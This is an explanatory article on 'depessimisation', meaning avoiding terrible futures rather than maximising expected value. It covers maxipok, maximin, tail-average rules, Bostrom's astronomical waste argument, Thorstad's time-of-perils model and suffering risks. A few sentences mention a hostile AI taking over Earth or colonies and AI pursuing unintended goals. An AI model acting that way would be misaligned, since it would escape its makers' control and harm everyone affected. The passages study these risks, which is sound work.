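# Depessimisation: avoiding terrible outcomes instead of seeking the best one in long-term risk strategy

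## What it means to aim away from the worst outcomes

Depessimisation is the aim of making sure that the long-term future does not turn out terribly. It contrasts with optimisation, the aim of making that future as good as possible. In decision theory, the study of rational choice under uncertainty, optimising means choosing the option that scores highest on some measure of value. The contrast matters for choices that could shape civilisation for centuries or longer, such as which technologies to develop first, how to guard against nuclear war and engineered plagues, and who should hold power over settlements beyond Earth. A depessimiser looks for a course of action that prevents terrible outcomes, and accepts many different futures as long as they avoid those outcomes. An optimiser weighs terrible outcomes, sometimes heavily, along with all the other possible outcomes to find the course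 with the highest expected value.

The word "depessimisation" is rare, and the idea more often goes by other descriptions. Anders Sandberg, a futurist who worked for many years at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, discussed it in *What Happens After Superintelligence?*, a Future of Life Institute podcast interview from July 2025. He suggested that people should perhaps shut and lock the doors to cruel future civilisations and existential threats, but leave the rest open because "we actually don't know the fundamentals of the universe". In *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill grants that avoiding near-term catastrophes such as extinction is one way to make the future go better, but his essays pursue a different way, which he regards as a complement to the first.

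Depessimisation has a close parallel in programming. The Haskell Foundation's *Philosophies of Optimization*, a guide for users of the Haskell programming language, recommends "non-pessimization" to people who write software for machines they know nothing about. This means giving the processor no needless work, and a modern chip will then run the program fast. The guide gives this advice because the programmers don't know the machine, much as Sandberg recommends keeping most options open because we don't know which future is best. Unlike a civilisation, though, a slow program can be rewritten and run again.

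Richard Ngo, an artificial intelligence researcher, uses the similar word "pessimization" in a different sense, to mean bringing about the opposite of one's goal, as when a campaign strengthens what it opposes. This can happen to people with any goal, including preventing disasters, so depessimisation is neither its opposite nor a protection against it.

### The long-term future

Avoiding the worst outcomes and seeking the best one would seldom lead to very different choices over a few decades, but they diverge when the whole future is at stake because the range of possible outcomes is so wide. In *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) define a trajectory as the path civilisation takes over the entire time it could continue to exist. They sort the possible paths into four classes, in which civilisation stays roughly as it is, suffers a catastrophe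 that does it significant harm, goes through a radical technological transformation, or spreads beyond its home planet. They judge the first unlikely to last into the distant future. If they are right, a long-term plan that assumes things will stay much as they are rests on an unlikely assumption.

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter most when people choose what to do now. It starts from neutrality about time. Sandberg explains in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), a final report on the institute's work, that someone who takes a time-neutral view finds the wellbeing of future people as pressing as that of people alive today. If future people could also vastly outnumber present ones, their combined wellbeing would outweigh that of people alive today.

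Longtermism is compatible with both aims, and each has longtermist supporters. Baum and colleagues list five priorities that a utilitarian who counts all welfare equally, whenever it occurs, might defend: reducing the risk of extinction, reducing the risk of a collapse from which advanced civilisation never returns, speeding up technological breakthroughs while making sure they improve lives, doing the same for space settlement, and improving welfare in the near term. A depessimiser would naturally choose the first two, while an optimiser could choose any of the five, depending on which threats are real and which efforts would make a difference.

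An optimiser usually judges options by expected value, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. An even chance of 10 units of value or nothing has an expected value of 5, so someone who goes by expected value alone is indifferent between that gamble and a certain 5. The calculation needs a common scale for good and bad outcomes, on which gains can offset losses. Shifting one percentage point of probability from an outcome worth −100 to one worth 0 is exactly as good as shifting one point from an outcome worth 0 to one worth 100. Most kinds of depessimiser object to letting gains offset losses this way, or want to limit it.

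Sandberg's report includes a photograph of an equation on an office whiteboard. The equation amounts to the optimiser's programme, which is to maximise the good minus the bad across the whole future that humanity can reach. Sandberg notes in the caption that some details remain to be worked out.

### What can go wrong

The best-known kind of terrible outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. *Beyond Existential Risk*, an article from Forethought, a research group that studies long-term strategy, uses a similar definition that covers intelligent life that began on Earth, not only humans.

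In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) refines the idea of human extinction to "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so only an early extinction can bear on a decision. It would be no loss in itself if humans evolved into a new species, or if other intelligent, sentient beings took their place and lived well. Nor does it matter whether the survivors live on Earth. Greaves points out that even this definition leaves out much of what worries people who study these risks. A nuclear war or pandemic might leave survivors who live at subsistence level and never rebuild. An oppressive regime might rule the whole world permanently. Climate change might permanently reduce the number of people the planet can feed without making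 extinction come sooner.

To include such cases, Greaves considers defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future, measured as the value that would be lost if humanity went extinct at once and painlessly. But this definition works only in hindsight. People who watched a dictatorship seize the world could not be sure whether they were living through an existential catastrophe, because if the regime fell soon afterwards, most of the future's value would survive. Greaves also imagines somebody who helps a stranger across the road and, through a chain of small accidents, changes which people are later born. If one of them founds a permanent tyranny a century later, helping the stranger seems to count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this result a little strange rather than plainly wrong, but it leads her to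 consider a definition based on lost expected value, which depends on what people could reasonably foresee. She adds that readers who prefer another theory of choice can substitute their own measure.

All of these definitions measure loss, which is an important limit for depessimisation. A civilisation might settle permanently for a comfortable, modest existence and lose most of its potential without anyone in it being miserable. Another might fill many star systems with flourishing lives but also have creatures in torment in some neglected part of its economy. The first may be the greater disaster when measured by lost potential, but many people who want to avoid terrible futures would fear the second far more.

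An s-risk, short for suffering risk, is the risk of a future of the second kind, with suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has existed so far. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) argues that people tend to ask whether humanity will go extinct or build a utopia, and so overlook that a surviving civilisation may be nothing like a utopia and that futures without humans could differ enormously in how much suffering they contain. The paper is mainly concerned with space colonisation, whether by humans or by artificial intelligence whose goals differ from those its makers intended, because expansion would multiply whatever the colonisers bring with them.

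Lock-in is any event after which values, institutions or the distribution of power become practically permanent, and it turns a bad period into a bad future. In the interview about doors, Sandberg asks what would have happened if the Romans had fixed their values for all later generations. People today would live in a world where compassion counted for little, and they would have no way to change it. A locked-in dictatorship is therefore among the first things a depessimiser wants to prevent. But the locked doors in Sandberg's picture are lock-ins too. Sandberg accepts this and speaks of "useful locks on the bad doors". Somebody still has to decide now which doors are bad. A permanent ban on cruelty, for example, requires a definition of cruelty, and a Roman definition would have left out much of what people now consider cruel.

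### Several rules that share a name

Almost every option, including doing nothing, carries some chance of disaster, so a depessimiser needs a rule for comparing those chances. Several rules fit the aim of avoiding the worst outcomes, and they can lead to different choices.

One way to depessimise is to set a minimum acceptable value, or floor, and choose the option most likely to lead to an outcome at or above it. Nick Bostrom, the founder of the Future of Humanity Institute, proposed the best-known rule of this type, maxipok, whose floor is the absence of existential catastrophe. Under such a rule, it doesn't matter how far above or below the floor an outcome lies, so an outcome just below the floor counts as the same failure as a hellish one, and a decent future counts as much as a splendid one.

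Maximin compares options by their worst possible outcomes and chooses the one whose worst outcome is least bad. Probability matters only in deciding which outcomes are possible, so a disaster with a one-in-a-million chance counts as much as the same disaster with a one-in-two chance. This makes maximin the most demanding form of depessimisation and, to its critics, the least reasonable.

Investors and insurers often prefer the tail average, also known as conditional value at risk. The chooser picks a share of outcomes, say the worst 10%, works out each option's average value within that share, and takes the option with the best average. This takes into account both how likely the disasters are, unlike maximin, and how bad they are, unlike a floor rule. With a tiny share the rule comes close to maximin, and with a share of 100% it is the same as expected value.

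A satisficer instead sets a standard, takes an option that meets it and stops looking. The standard can apply to any of the measures above, so it might be an expected value of at least 10 or at least a 65% chance of an acceptable outcome. A depessimiser may well satisfice, reasoning that once a plan is safe enough, the effort of perfecting it could go elsewhere. But satisficing doesn't require any special concern with disasters, since someone can set a standard for good outcomes and ignore the bad ones.

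### One choice among three strategies

Suppose a civilisation can follow one of three strategies, and its future will take one of four forms. A great future has a value of 100 and an acceptable one a value of 20. An empty future, in which intelligent life has died out, has a value of 0. A terrible future, full of misery that nobody can end, has a value of −100. Strategy A is a bold attempt at the great future. Strategy B is more careful, giving up most of the chance of a great future for a very good chance of an acceptable one. Strategy C avoids every technology that could make the future terrible, but leaves the civilisation poorly defended against extinction.

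| | Strategy A | Strategy B | Strategy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a great future (100) | 30% | 5% | 0% |
| Chance of an acceptable future (20) | 40% | 85% | 60% |
| Chance of an empty future (0) | 25% | 8% | 40% |
| Chance of a terrible future (−100) | 5% | 2% | 0% |
| Expected value | 33 | 20 | 12 |
| Chance of acceptable or better | 70% | 90% | 60% |
| Worst possible outcome | −100 | −100 | 0 |
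| Average of the worst 10% | −50 | −20 | 0 |

The optimiser chooses A because it has the highest expected value, at 33, compared with 20 for B and 12 for C. A's 33 is 30 from the great future plus 8 from the acceptable one, minus 5 for the terrible one. A depessimiser who sets the floor at an acceptable future chooses B, which reaches that floor nine times in ten. A depessimiser who follows maximin chooses C, the only strategy with no chance of the terrible future. C also has the best average across the worst 10% of outcomes. Under A, half of those outcomes are terrible and half are empty, so the average is −50. Under B, one-fifth are terrible and the rest are empty, so the average is −20. Under C, all are empty, so the average is 0.

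So each strategy is the right choice for somebody. Two of the three choosers can fairly call themselves depessimisers, and neither is making a mistake. The first treats an empty future and a terrible one as equal failures, and so finds C unattractive because it has a 40% chance of failing. The second thinks the civilisation can accept the risk of C's failures but not B's 2% chance of endless misery.

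A satisficer's choice depends on the standard. If the standard is an expected value of at least 10, all three strategies pass, and the satisficer may choose any of them. If it is a 65% chance of an acceptable future or better, only A and B pass. Neither standard gives a reason to prefer the strategy with the smaller chance of a terrible outcome.

A ranking by tail average can depend heavily on the size of the tail, which may look like a technical detail. If the tail is smaller than the worst 20% of outcomes, C ranks first. At exactly 20%, B ties with C because B's tail now includes enough acceptable futures to offset the terrible ones. B then ranks first until the tail reaches about 79%, above which the average includes enough of A's great futures for A to rank first. A person could describe any of these choices as improving the worst part of the distribution, because that description doesn't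 specify how large the worst part is.

The example also shows that an optimiser doesn't necessarily gamble with disaster in pursuit of the best outcome. Suppose an optimiser has already adopted A and can now make one improvement to it. Moving one percentage point of probability from the terrible future to the acceptable one adds 1.2 to the expected value, while moving one point from the acceptable future to the great one adds only 0.8. If the two improvements require the same resources, the optimiser works on preventing the disaster. Greaves notes that even a tiny reduction in the chance of an existential catastrophe could plausibly have very high expected value, and this is why so many people who reason as optimisers spend their careers on catastrophic risk, doing daily work that may look exactly like a depessimiser's.

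The difference shows when the option more likely to lead to a great future is also the less safe one, as with A and B. Choosing A over B raises the probability of a great future by 25 percentage points, which adds 25 to the expected value. It also lowers the probability of an acceptable future by 45 points, which subtracts 9, and raises the probability of a terrible one by 3 points, which subtracts 3. A therefore has the higher expected value by 13. The probability of extinction is also 17 points higher under A, but this doesn't affect the total because an empty future has a value of 0 by assumption.

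### Where the floor lies, and whether an empty future is terrible

A person who claims to be avoiding the worst outcomes has said very little until they specify how bad an outcome has to be to count as one, and whether a future with no one in it is that bad.

A depessimiser could choose any of the three options in the table, depending on where they set the floor. If the floor is an acceptable future, B is best. If only a great future clears the floor, the chances for A, B and C are 30%, 5% and 0%, so the depessimiser chooses A and is in effect an optimiser. If even an empty future clears it, the chances are 95%, 98% and 100%, so the depessimiser chooses C.

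Two works give reasons to raise the threshold for an acceptable future. *"Disappointing Futures" Might Be As Important As Existential Risks* considers futures that escape existential catastrophe but still fall far short of what was possible, and concludes that they matter about as much as the catastrophes do. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* argues that most of the achievable value lies in a narrow range of the outcomes humanity could bring about. In the table above, an acceptable future has only a fifth of the value of a great one, so a reader of these works might well question whether it is acceptable.

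A depessimiser can set a more stable floor for acceptable futures by not defining it relative to the best achievable one. If "acceptable" means a certain fraction of the best achievable value, then each discovery that the best is better than anyone thought raises the floor, and a future that was acceptable can fall below it even though nothing in that future has got worse. The floor is more stable if it describes how things go for those who live in the future, for example that their lives are worth living, that they are free from tyranny, and that they can still correct their mistakes. Such a floor is harder to express as a number, and people may disagree about what belongs in it, but they will be disagreeing about what makes a future bad rather than how good a future could be.

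People disagree more deeply about the empty future. Greaves explains why philosophers dispute whether early extinction would be enormously bad, or bad at all. On the total view, which measures a state of affairs by the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives, an early end forfeits a vast amount of good. The implications are less clear on a "person-affecting" view, which holds that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, because people who never exist cannot lose anything. Those who give relieving suffering strong priority over increasing happiness are also less likely to find extinction bad. And some people hold that humans harm other animals so much that early human extinction would be a net gain even on the total view. Baum and colleagues note that people slaughtered an estimated 68 billion animals for food in 2012. A substantial fraction of those animals suffered in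 factory farms, plausibly enough to make the world's total welfare negative at present.

Roger Crisp's *Pessimism about the future* goes further and considers the end of all sentient life on Earth. Crisp argues that the common assumption that this would be bad overall is no more reasonable than the contrary view. His argument depends on a possible discontinuity in value, where some things, agonising torture above all, may be so bad that no amount of good can make up for them. If so, a future containing such torture might be worse than a future containing nothing, even if it also contained an enormous amount of happiness. In the example, no finite number could then represent the value of the terrible future, and the expected values in the table could no longer be used to choose between options.

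A person can rank the empty future above many others without making it a goal. The Center for Reducing Suffering discusses "minimalist" views, on which doing good always means lessening something bad. It replies to critics who suppose that minimalists must long for an empty world, arguing that minimalists have no prior reason to single it out as their ideal, and that steering by any ideal end state, empty or full, can easily do more harm than good. It recommends principles that tend to have good consequences across all of space and time, as far as anyone can estimate them. This approach shares the depessimiser's caution, but it judges principles by their expected value.

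The disagreement also affects how "existential catastrophe" is defined. Under Greaves's broader definitions, an event is an existential catastrophe if it is about as bad as premature extinction, or worse. If extinction is not very bad, these definitions need a different benchmark. Greaves leaves open what it should be, but observes that even people untroubled by extinction would probably still want to call a permanent global tyranny a catastrophe.

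Whether an empty future counts as terrible makes a practical difference to a depessimiser. Suppose the civilisation in the example decides that an empty future is as bad as a terrible one and gives it −100 as well. The expected values of A, B and C become 8, 12 and −28, so even the optimiser now chooses the careful strategy. A depessimiser who follows maximin can no longer choose between the strategies, because all three can now end at −100.

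## The case for securing an acceptable future

Nick Bostrom argues that optimisers who want to bring about as many worthwhile lives as possible should concentrate on preventing existential catastrophe. In practice, they would then behave much like depessimisers.

### Why safety comes before speed

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins by arguing that a civilisation that delays settling the stars loses lives it could have supported, because their energy is already going unused. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10¹³ stars. Bostrom supposes that an advanced civilisation could get 10⁴² computing operations per second from each star, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷. The supercluster could then support 10³⁸ minds at once, or about 10³⁸ lives per century, so about 10²⁹ potential lives are lost with each second of delay. A more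 cautious estimate, for readers who doubt that simulated people would count, assumes 10 billion biological humans around each star. Each second of delay would still mean the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives.

These numbers support putting safety before speed, although they may seem to support the fastest possible technological progress. A civilisation that destroys itself loses the whole future, while a delay loses only a small part of it. Galaxies last for billions of years, and people today could hasten or delay settlement by years or decades at most. If the usable future lasts a billion years and is equally good throughout, raising the probability of getting it by one percentage point is worth 1% of that time, or 10 million years. Bostrom likewise estimates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. The number of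 lives per star doesn't affect this comparison because it multiplies both sides. Someone who thinks Bostrom's population estimates are a trillion times too high should therefore still prefer safety to speed, as long as the future is long.

The argument assumes that future lives will be worth living, that their value adds up, and that a life counts equally whenever it is lived. Bostrom thinks the conclusion would hold even if the last two assumptions were loosened somewhat. It doesn't hold on a person-affecting view, where sudden extinction would deprive the six billion people alive in 2003 of about 40 years of life each. Bostrom considers that loss comparable to other great tragedies such as poverty, hunger and disease. If new medicine might let some people alive today live long enough to benefit from space settlement, they have a reason to want settlement soon. A person-affecting utilitarian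 would have to weigh the risk that these people die of old age against the risk that everyone dies in a catastrophe.

Population estimates matter more when the alternative to safety is another good cause, such as saving lives now. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) makes this comparison counting only future lives on Earth. If Earth sustained a population of one billion for a billion years, that would amount to about 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. Reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives in expectation.

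One objection is that people may choose not to fill the space available. Mathers (2025), in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, relays the argument that birth rates fall as countries get richer, eventually to below replacement level. In the same online discussion, Ryan Greenblatt replied that low fertility is unlikely to last, because natural selection favours people who have more children, and that some people already want to create vast numbers of digital minds. Bostrom's Earth-only figure assumes a population of a billion, far fewer than are alive today, so it doesn't depend on either reply being right about very large populations, but it does require that population to last for a billion years.

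### The maxipok rule

Bostrom proposed maxipok in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks* and restated it in 2013. Under maxipok, people acting out of an impersonal concern for humanity as a whole should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without existential catastrophe.

An OK outcome is more demanding than the name suggests. In the 2013 paper, Bostrom lists four ways to miss it. All refer to technological maturity, the point at which a civilisation has nearly the greatest productivity and control over nature it could ever have. Humanity could die out before reaching maturity, or survive and never reach it. It could reach maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed", or reach it in good condition and later ruin its prospects. A flaw is dismal if it lets humanity achieve only a small part of the value it could have had. A rich civilisation of machines without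 consciousness would be dismally flawed, and so would one full of minds far less happy than they could have been.

This floor depends on the best achievable future, so a modest but contented civilisation may fall below it, along with extinction and endless torture. Many depessimisers would happily accept such a civilisation.

Bostrom qualifies maxipok in several ways. It is at best a rule of thumb, since there are moral ends besides preventing existential catastrophe. Its purpose is to help altruists set priorities instead of spreading their efforts over projects that feel good but achieve little. Bostrom also notes that ethicists have not settled how to handle infinite values and extremely small probabilities. This is a significant gap in an argument that multiplies enormous values by tiny probabilities. Finally, existential catastrophes are not bad by definition, and one could even be beneficial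 if it prevented a worse one that was otherwise certain to happen.

The 2002 paper calls maxipok "a kind of satisficing rule", which is only partly right. Maxipok ignores differences between acceptable outcomes, but under this rule a higher probability of reaching one is always better.

A little algebra shows how an optimiser can arrive at this rule. Let p be the probability of an OK outcome, G the average value of the OK outcomes, and B the average value of all the others. The expected value of an option is then

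pG + (1 − p)B = B + p(G − B).

If the available options differ very little in the value of success (G) and the value of failure (B), and G is greater than B, the option with the highest probability of success (p) also has the highest expected value. Maxipok is then a shortcut to the option an optimiser would choose. It is justified by optimisation, but a person who follows it is depessimising in practice, because they compare options only by their chance of failure and don't ask how good success would be.

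The shortcut can go wrong when options differ in G. In the three-strategy example, acceptable or better futures have an average value of about 54 under the bold strategy A and about 24 under the careful strategy B, so A has the higher expected value even though B is more likely to lead to an acceptable future. William MacAskill and Guive Assadi criticise maxipok on this ground, arguing that people can affect how good the future is even if no catastrophe happens.

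Bostrom sets a high floor for what counts as an OK outcome, which reduces the conflict between maxipok and expected value. The higher the floor, the less the outcomes above it can differ in value, and the more closely maxipok approximates expected value. If only a great future counts as OK, maxipok also favours A.

### Keeping options open

Another argument for securing the future first is that we may not know which future would be best. Bostrom suggests in the 2013 paper that our understanding of value may be confused, and that we may not yet even be able to imagine the best outcomes. If so, it is valuable to preserve and improve humanity's ability to recognise what is good and steer towards it. Bostrom imagines a fully reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wants. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, they might choose a future that looked ideal at the time but turned out to be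 dismally flawed.

Keeping options open requires continued progress. Bostrom compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air. If it hovers to save fuel, it will crash when the fuel runs out, so it does better to burn fuel faster and reach space. Humanity likewise needs more knowledge, better coordination and more advanced technology, but the order in which they arrive matters. A technology that lets many individuals cause mass destruction could be fatal if it arrives before people can coordinate to control it, a worry Bostrom later developed into the vulnerable world hypothesis.

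The philosopher Toby Ord turned the argument into a plan, which he summarised in a 2019 talk about his book *The Precipice*. Humanity should first reach "existential security", where existential risk is low and stays low. It should then take as long as it needs for a "long reflection" on which futures would be best, and only afterwards try to achieve its full potential. Ord observes that moral philosophers have worked mainly on wrong actions and bad outcomes, and that the study of what would be very good is much less advanced. This is a reason to prevent disasters now and leave the choice of a great future to people who understand it better.

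*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects interviews in which MacAskill makes a similar case. His example is Aristotle, who was highly intelligent and morally serious but defended slavery. People today probably hold some views that are just as bad, and they should correct them before making them permanent across many star systems. He suggests that the long reflection might take tens of thousands of years or more. By the arithmetic of *Astronomical Waste*, a delay of 10,000 years loses about as much value as adding a thousandth of a percentage point of existential risk, so the reflection would be worthwhile if it improved humanity's chances by more than that.

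Lukas Gloor, in an essay that MichaelA quotes, objects that people often exaggerate this kind of option value when discussing moral views that prioritise making bad outcomes less likely. They hope that if such a view is correct, wise descendants will discover this and act on it. Gloor replies that a future run by careful altruists who are willing to change their minds is already one of the least dangerous. Gloor thinks most expected suffering comes from futures that pass a point of no return by accident, with nobody compassionate in control, and that preserving humanity's options does little about those futures. Gloor still gives the argument some weight, because later generations will know more and may discover risks that people now overlook.

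The objection is strong against a policy of preventing extinction and leaving everything else for later, but weaker against Ord's plan. A permanent tyranny also destroys humanity's options, so existential security requires preventing it. Descendants need to be free to reflect and able to act on their conclusions, so the argument for his plan supports protecting open institutions as well as human lives. But it gives no reason to treat a future full of torment as worse than any other future without options.

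### What one safer century is worth

All these arguments assume that if humanity avoids catastrophe now, it will probably have a long future. The philosopher David Thorstad (2022) questions this assumption in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, using Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski's model. Thorstad accepts expected value and the importance of future people for the sake of argument, and asks how valuable it would be to make this century safer.

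In the simplest version, every century of human existence has the same value, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r. Nothing of value happens after extinction. Humanity gets the value of the first century only if it survives it, with probability 1 − r. It gets the value of the second only if it survives both, with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

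v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r,

because each term is 1 − r times the one before, and a series of this kind adds up to its first term divided by one minus that ratio. If the risk is 20% per century, the future is worth 0.8v/0.2, or just 4v. If the risk is 0.1%, it is worth 999v.

Now suppose somebody reduces this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises from 1 − r to 1 − r + fr, an increase of fr. If humanity survives, it gets this century's value and the chance of all later ones, which together are worth

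v[1 + (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + …] = v/r.

The gain is the increase in the chance of survival multiplied by the value of survival, or fr × v/r = fv, so it does not depend on the risk r.

Halving this century's risk is worth half of v whether the risk is 20% or 2%, which is surprising because it seems more urgent to reduce a large risk than a small one. Halving a 20% risk removes ten percentage points, but survival is then worth only 5v because later centuries are just as dangerous. Halving a 2% risk removes only one percentage point, but survival is worth 50v. No reduction in this century's risk alone can be worth more than v, however long humanity might last in principle. Removing a single percentage point is worth 0.05v when the risk is 20% and 0.5v when it is 2%, so by that measure high risk makes the work less valuable.

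The conflict with Bostrom's figure of 10 million years arises because Bostrom means a percentage point off the total risk that humanity never achieves its long future, while Thorstad means a point off the risk in one century. If every later century is just as dangerous, surviving this one hardly changes the chance of a long future. At a 20% risk per century, humanity has about one chance in five billion of lasting 10,000 years. Someone following maxipok would still prefer a safer century, but the chance of success would remain minute.

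A value of fv can be large by ordinary standards. A century of human existence contains billions of lives, so reducing this century's risk by a tenth would be an extraordinary achievement. *High risk, low reward*, a later version of Thorstad's argument, accepts that work on existential risk may be quite valuable, and that some of it may be worthwhile for the sake of people alive today. It disputes the claim that such work is astronomically more valuable than fighting poverty or disease. If an action reduces this century's risk by only a trillionth, helping several people out of poverty might do more good.

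Both assumptions of the simple model, constant value and influence over a single century, can be changed. Later centuries may be more valuable because humanity grows and spreads. If value rises with the square of the number of centuries, a 10% cut in a 20% risk is worth 4.5v. If it rises with the cube, as it might if humanity settled space in every direction, the same cut is worth 60.5v. Growth makes a much greater difference when risk is low. With cubic growth and a risk of 0.02% per century, a 10% cut is worth about 75 billion v. An action may also reduce the risk in every century, not just this one. With constant value and a 20% risk, a permanent 10% cut is worth about 0.56v, and even a permanent 90% cut is worth only 45v. Safety is astronomically valuable only if humanity reaches a state in which the remaining risk is very low.

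### Whether the danger will pass

Many people who think the present risk is high also think it is temporary. They believe humanity is living through a "time of perils", an idea usually credited to the astronomer Carl Sagan, in which people have gained the power to destroy themselves before learning to control it. They expect the risk to fall and stay low if humanity survives this period.

In *The Precipice*, a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, Ord reasons that humanity has survived some 2,000 centuries of natural hazards, so the natural risk must be below about one in a thousand per century. In a 2019 talk, Ord uses the fossil record to support a lower figure of about one in 10,000. But Ord puts the total risk over the coming century at roughly one in six, mainly because of engineered pandemics, artificial intelligence and dangers nobody has foreseen. At one in six per century,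 humanity's chance of lasting 2,000 years is below 3%, so people will either reduce the risk or destroy themselves. This is a good argument that the dangerous period will be short, but not that it will end well.

Thorstad adds such a period to the model. For N centuries, including this one, the risk is r. After that it is a lower figure, s, for good, and a future that begins at that point is worth S = v(1 − s)/s. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction f is now worth

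fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹S.

The first part is the gain during the dangerous centuries, which is always less than v. The second part is the extra chance of surviving this century, multiplied by the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries and by the value of the safe future beyond them. The table gives the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk when the risk is 20% throughout the dangerous period.

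| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

Safety can be very valuable, but only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. *High risk, low reward* compares someone who faces a 20% chance of dying each day of a weekend with someone who faces the same daily risk for a year. The first has good reason to make large sacrifices to survive until Monday, while the second will almost certainly die whatever they do and may prefer to enjoy the time they have.

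Thorstad examines three reasons to expect a short dangerous period followed by lasting safety, and finds none strong enough. The first is that humanity will become wiser. Better institutions might make governments care about more people and look further ahead, but Thorstad doubts that the change would be large enough. Even if a country with 5% of the world's population came to care about everyone in the world, it would care about only 20 times as many people as before.

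Another possibility is that richer societies will spend more on safety. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they should move resources into safety. But in that model consumption causes the risk, while most people who worry about extinction blame new technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a system that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could deflect them towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, although each country has a reason to leave the cost to others.

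Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but these account for very little of the risk in estimates like Ord's. Travellers could carry an engineered disease to Mars, and a hostile artificial intelligence that had taken over the Earth could probably also take over a small colony. Settlements many light years apart would be safer, but building them would take millennia. Based on these replies, Thorstad judged in 2022 that the time of perils hypothesis was "probably false". In the later version, he concludes more cautiously that the hypothesis lacks good support, and he sets aside the possibility that artificial intelligence could end the dangerous period.

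*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, disputes the assumption that risk stays constant. Some dangers, such as nuclear war, recur for as long as the weapons exist, but others come from a transition that humanity makes once. If people survive the arrival of artificial intelligence far more capable than they are, they may not have to face that danger again. Nobody knows the true rate of risk either, which makes long survival much more likely than a single middling estimate implies. A steady risk of 0.1% a year leaves less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. But if a rate of 0.01% a year is equally likely, the chance is about 18%, almost entirely because the lower rate might be correct.

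The reply puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at five or ten per cent. In Thorstad's model, even that could be enough. If the dangerous period lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to one in ten million per century, a 10% cut in this century's risk would be worth about 160,000v. A 5% chance of such a future makes the cut worth about 8,000v, while a one-in-a-million chance would add only 0.16v. The disagreement is therefore largely about how likely lasting safety is, and the estimate of five or ten per cent is, as its author admits, a subjective judgement. Thorstad's point that future technology may be even more dangerous is a reason to lower the estimate, but it would have to be very low to make the long future irrelevant.

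Lasting safety doesn't require existential risk to reach zero. *The Precipice*, as quoted in *What is existential security*, gives the example of a risk that starts at 1% per century and falls by a tenth each century, to 0.9%, then 0.81%. The chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would then be just over 90%. If the risk stayed at 1%, humanity would last about 100 centuries on average. Anyone who wants to secure an acceptable future therefore has reason to build institutions that will keep reducing risk, as well as to deal with this century's dangers.

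The most reliable ways to keep risk low may conflict with keeping options open. The reply to Thorstad suggests that a benevolent artificial intelligence with a permanent advantage over all its rivals might remove the other existential risks. This would be a lock-in, so nobody could correct the mistake if its makers had misjudged what was benevolent. Bostrom similarly warns that global coordination strong enough to monitor the entire population for ever could, without adequate safeguards, lead to a permanent repressive regime, which is one of the catastrophes it was supposed to prevent.

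## The case for preventing the very worst futures first

In the arguments for existential security, extinction, permanent tyranny and endless torment all count as ways for humanity to lose its future. Many depessimisers put torment in a separate category. If a future full of suffering is far worse than an empty one, a civilisation that counts both as the same failure might lower its risk of extinction and still make its prospects worse.

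Lukas Gloor and David Althaus, in their paper for the Center on Long-Term Risk, show that an s-risk can be enormous without being an existential risk. They imagine an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings, more than a million billion for every person alive today, in a future that already contains 10³⁵ happy ones. Only one being in ten billion would be unhappy, so humanity would have lost almost none of its potential, and the event would not be an existential catastrophe.

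### Why suffering might count for more than happiness

Karl Popper wrote in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that there is "no symmetry between suffering and happiness". Someone in pain makes a direct moral appeal for help, but someone already doing well makes no similar appeal to be made happier. Popper therefore wanted to replace the utilitarian demand for the greatest happiness with a demand for the least avoidable suffering for all. He admitted that rational argument could not completely settle the matter. He was writing mainly about totalitarianism, not the far future, and called his political writing of those years his "war effort", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*.

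A mild way to apply the idea is to choose an exchange rate, the amount of happiness needed to make up for one unit of suffering. Althaus and Gloor point out that preventing extinction is then good only if the expected ratio of future happiness to future suffering is higher than the exchange rate. In the three-strategy example, the bold strategy A has 38 points of expected good and 5 of expected bad, a ratio of 7.6. The careful strategy B has 22 and 2, a ratio of 11. Someone with an exchange rate of 10 would rank B above certain extinction and A below it.

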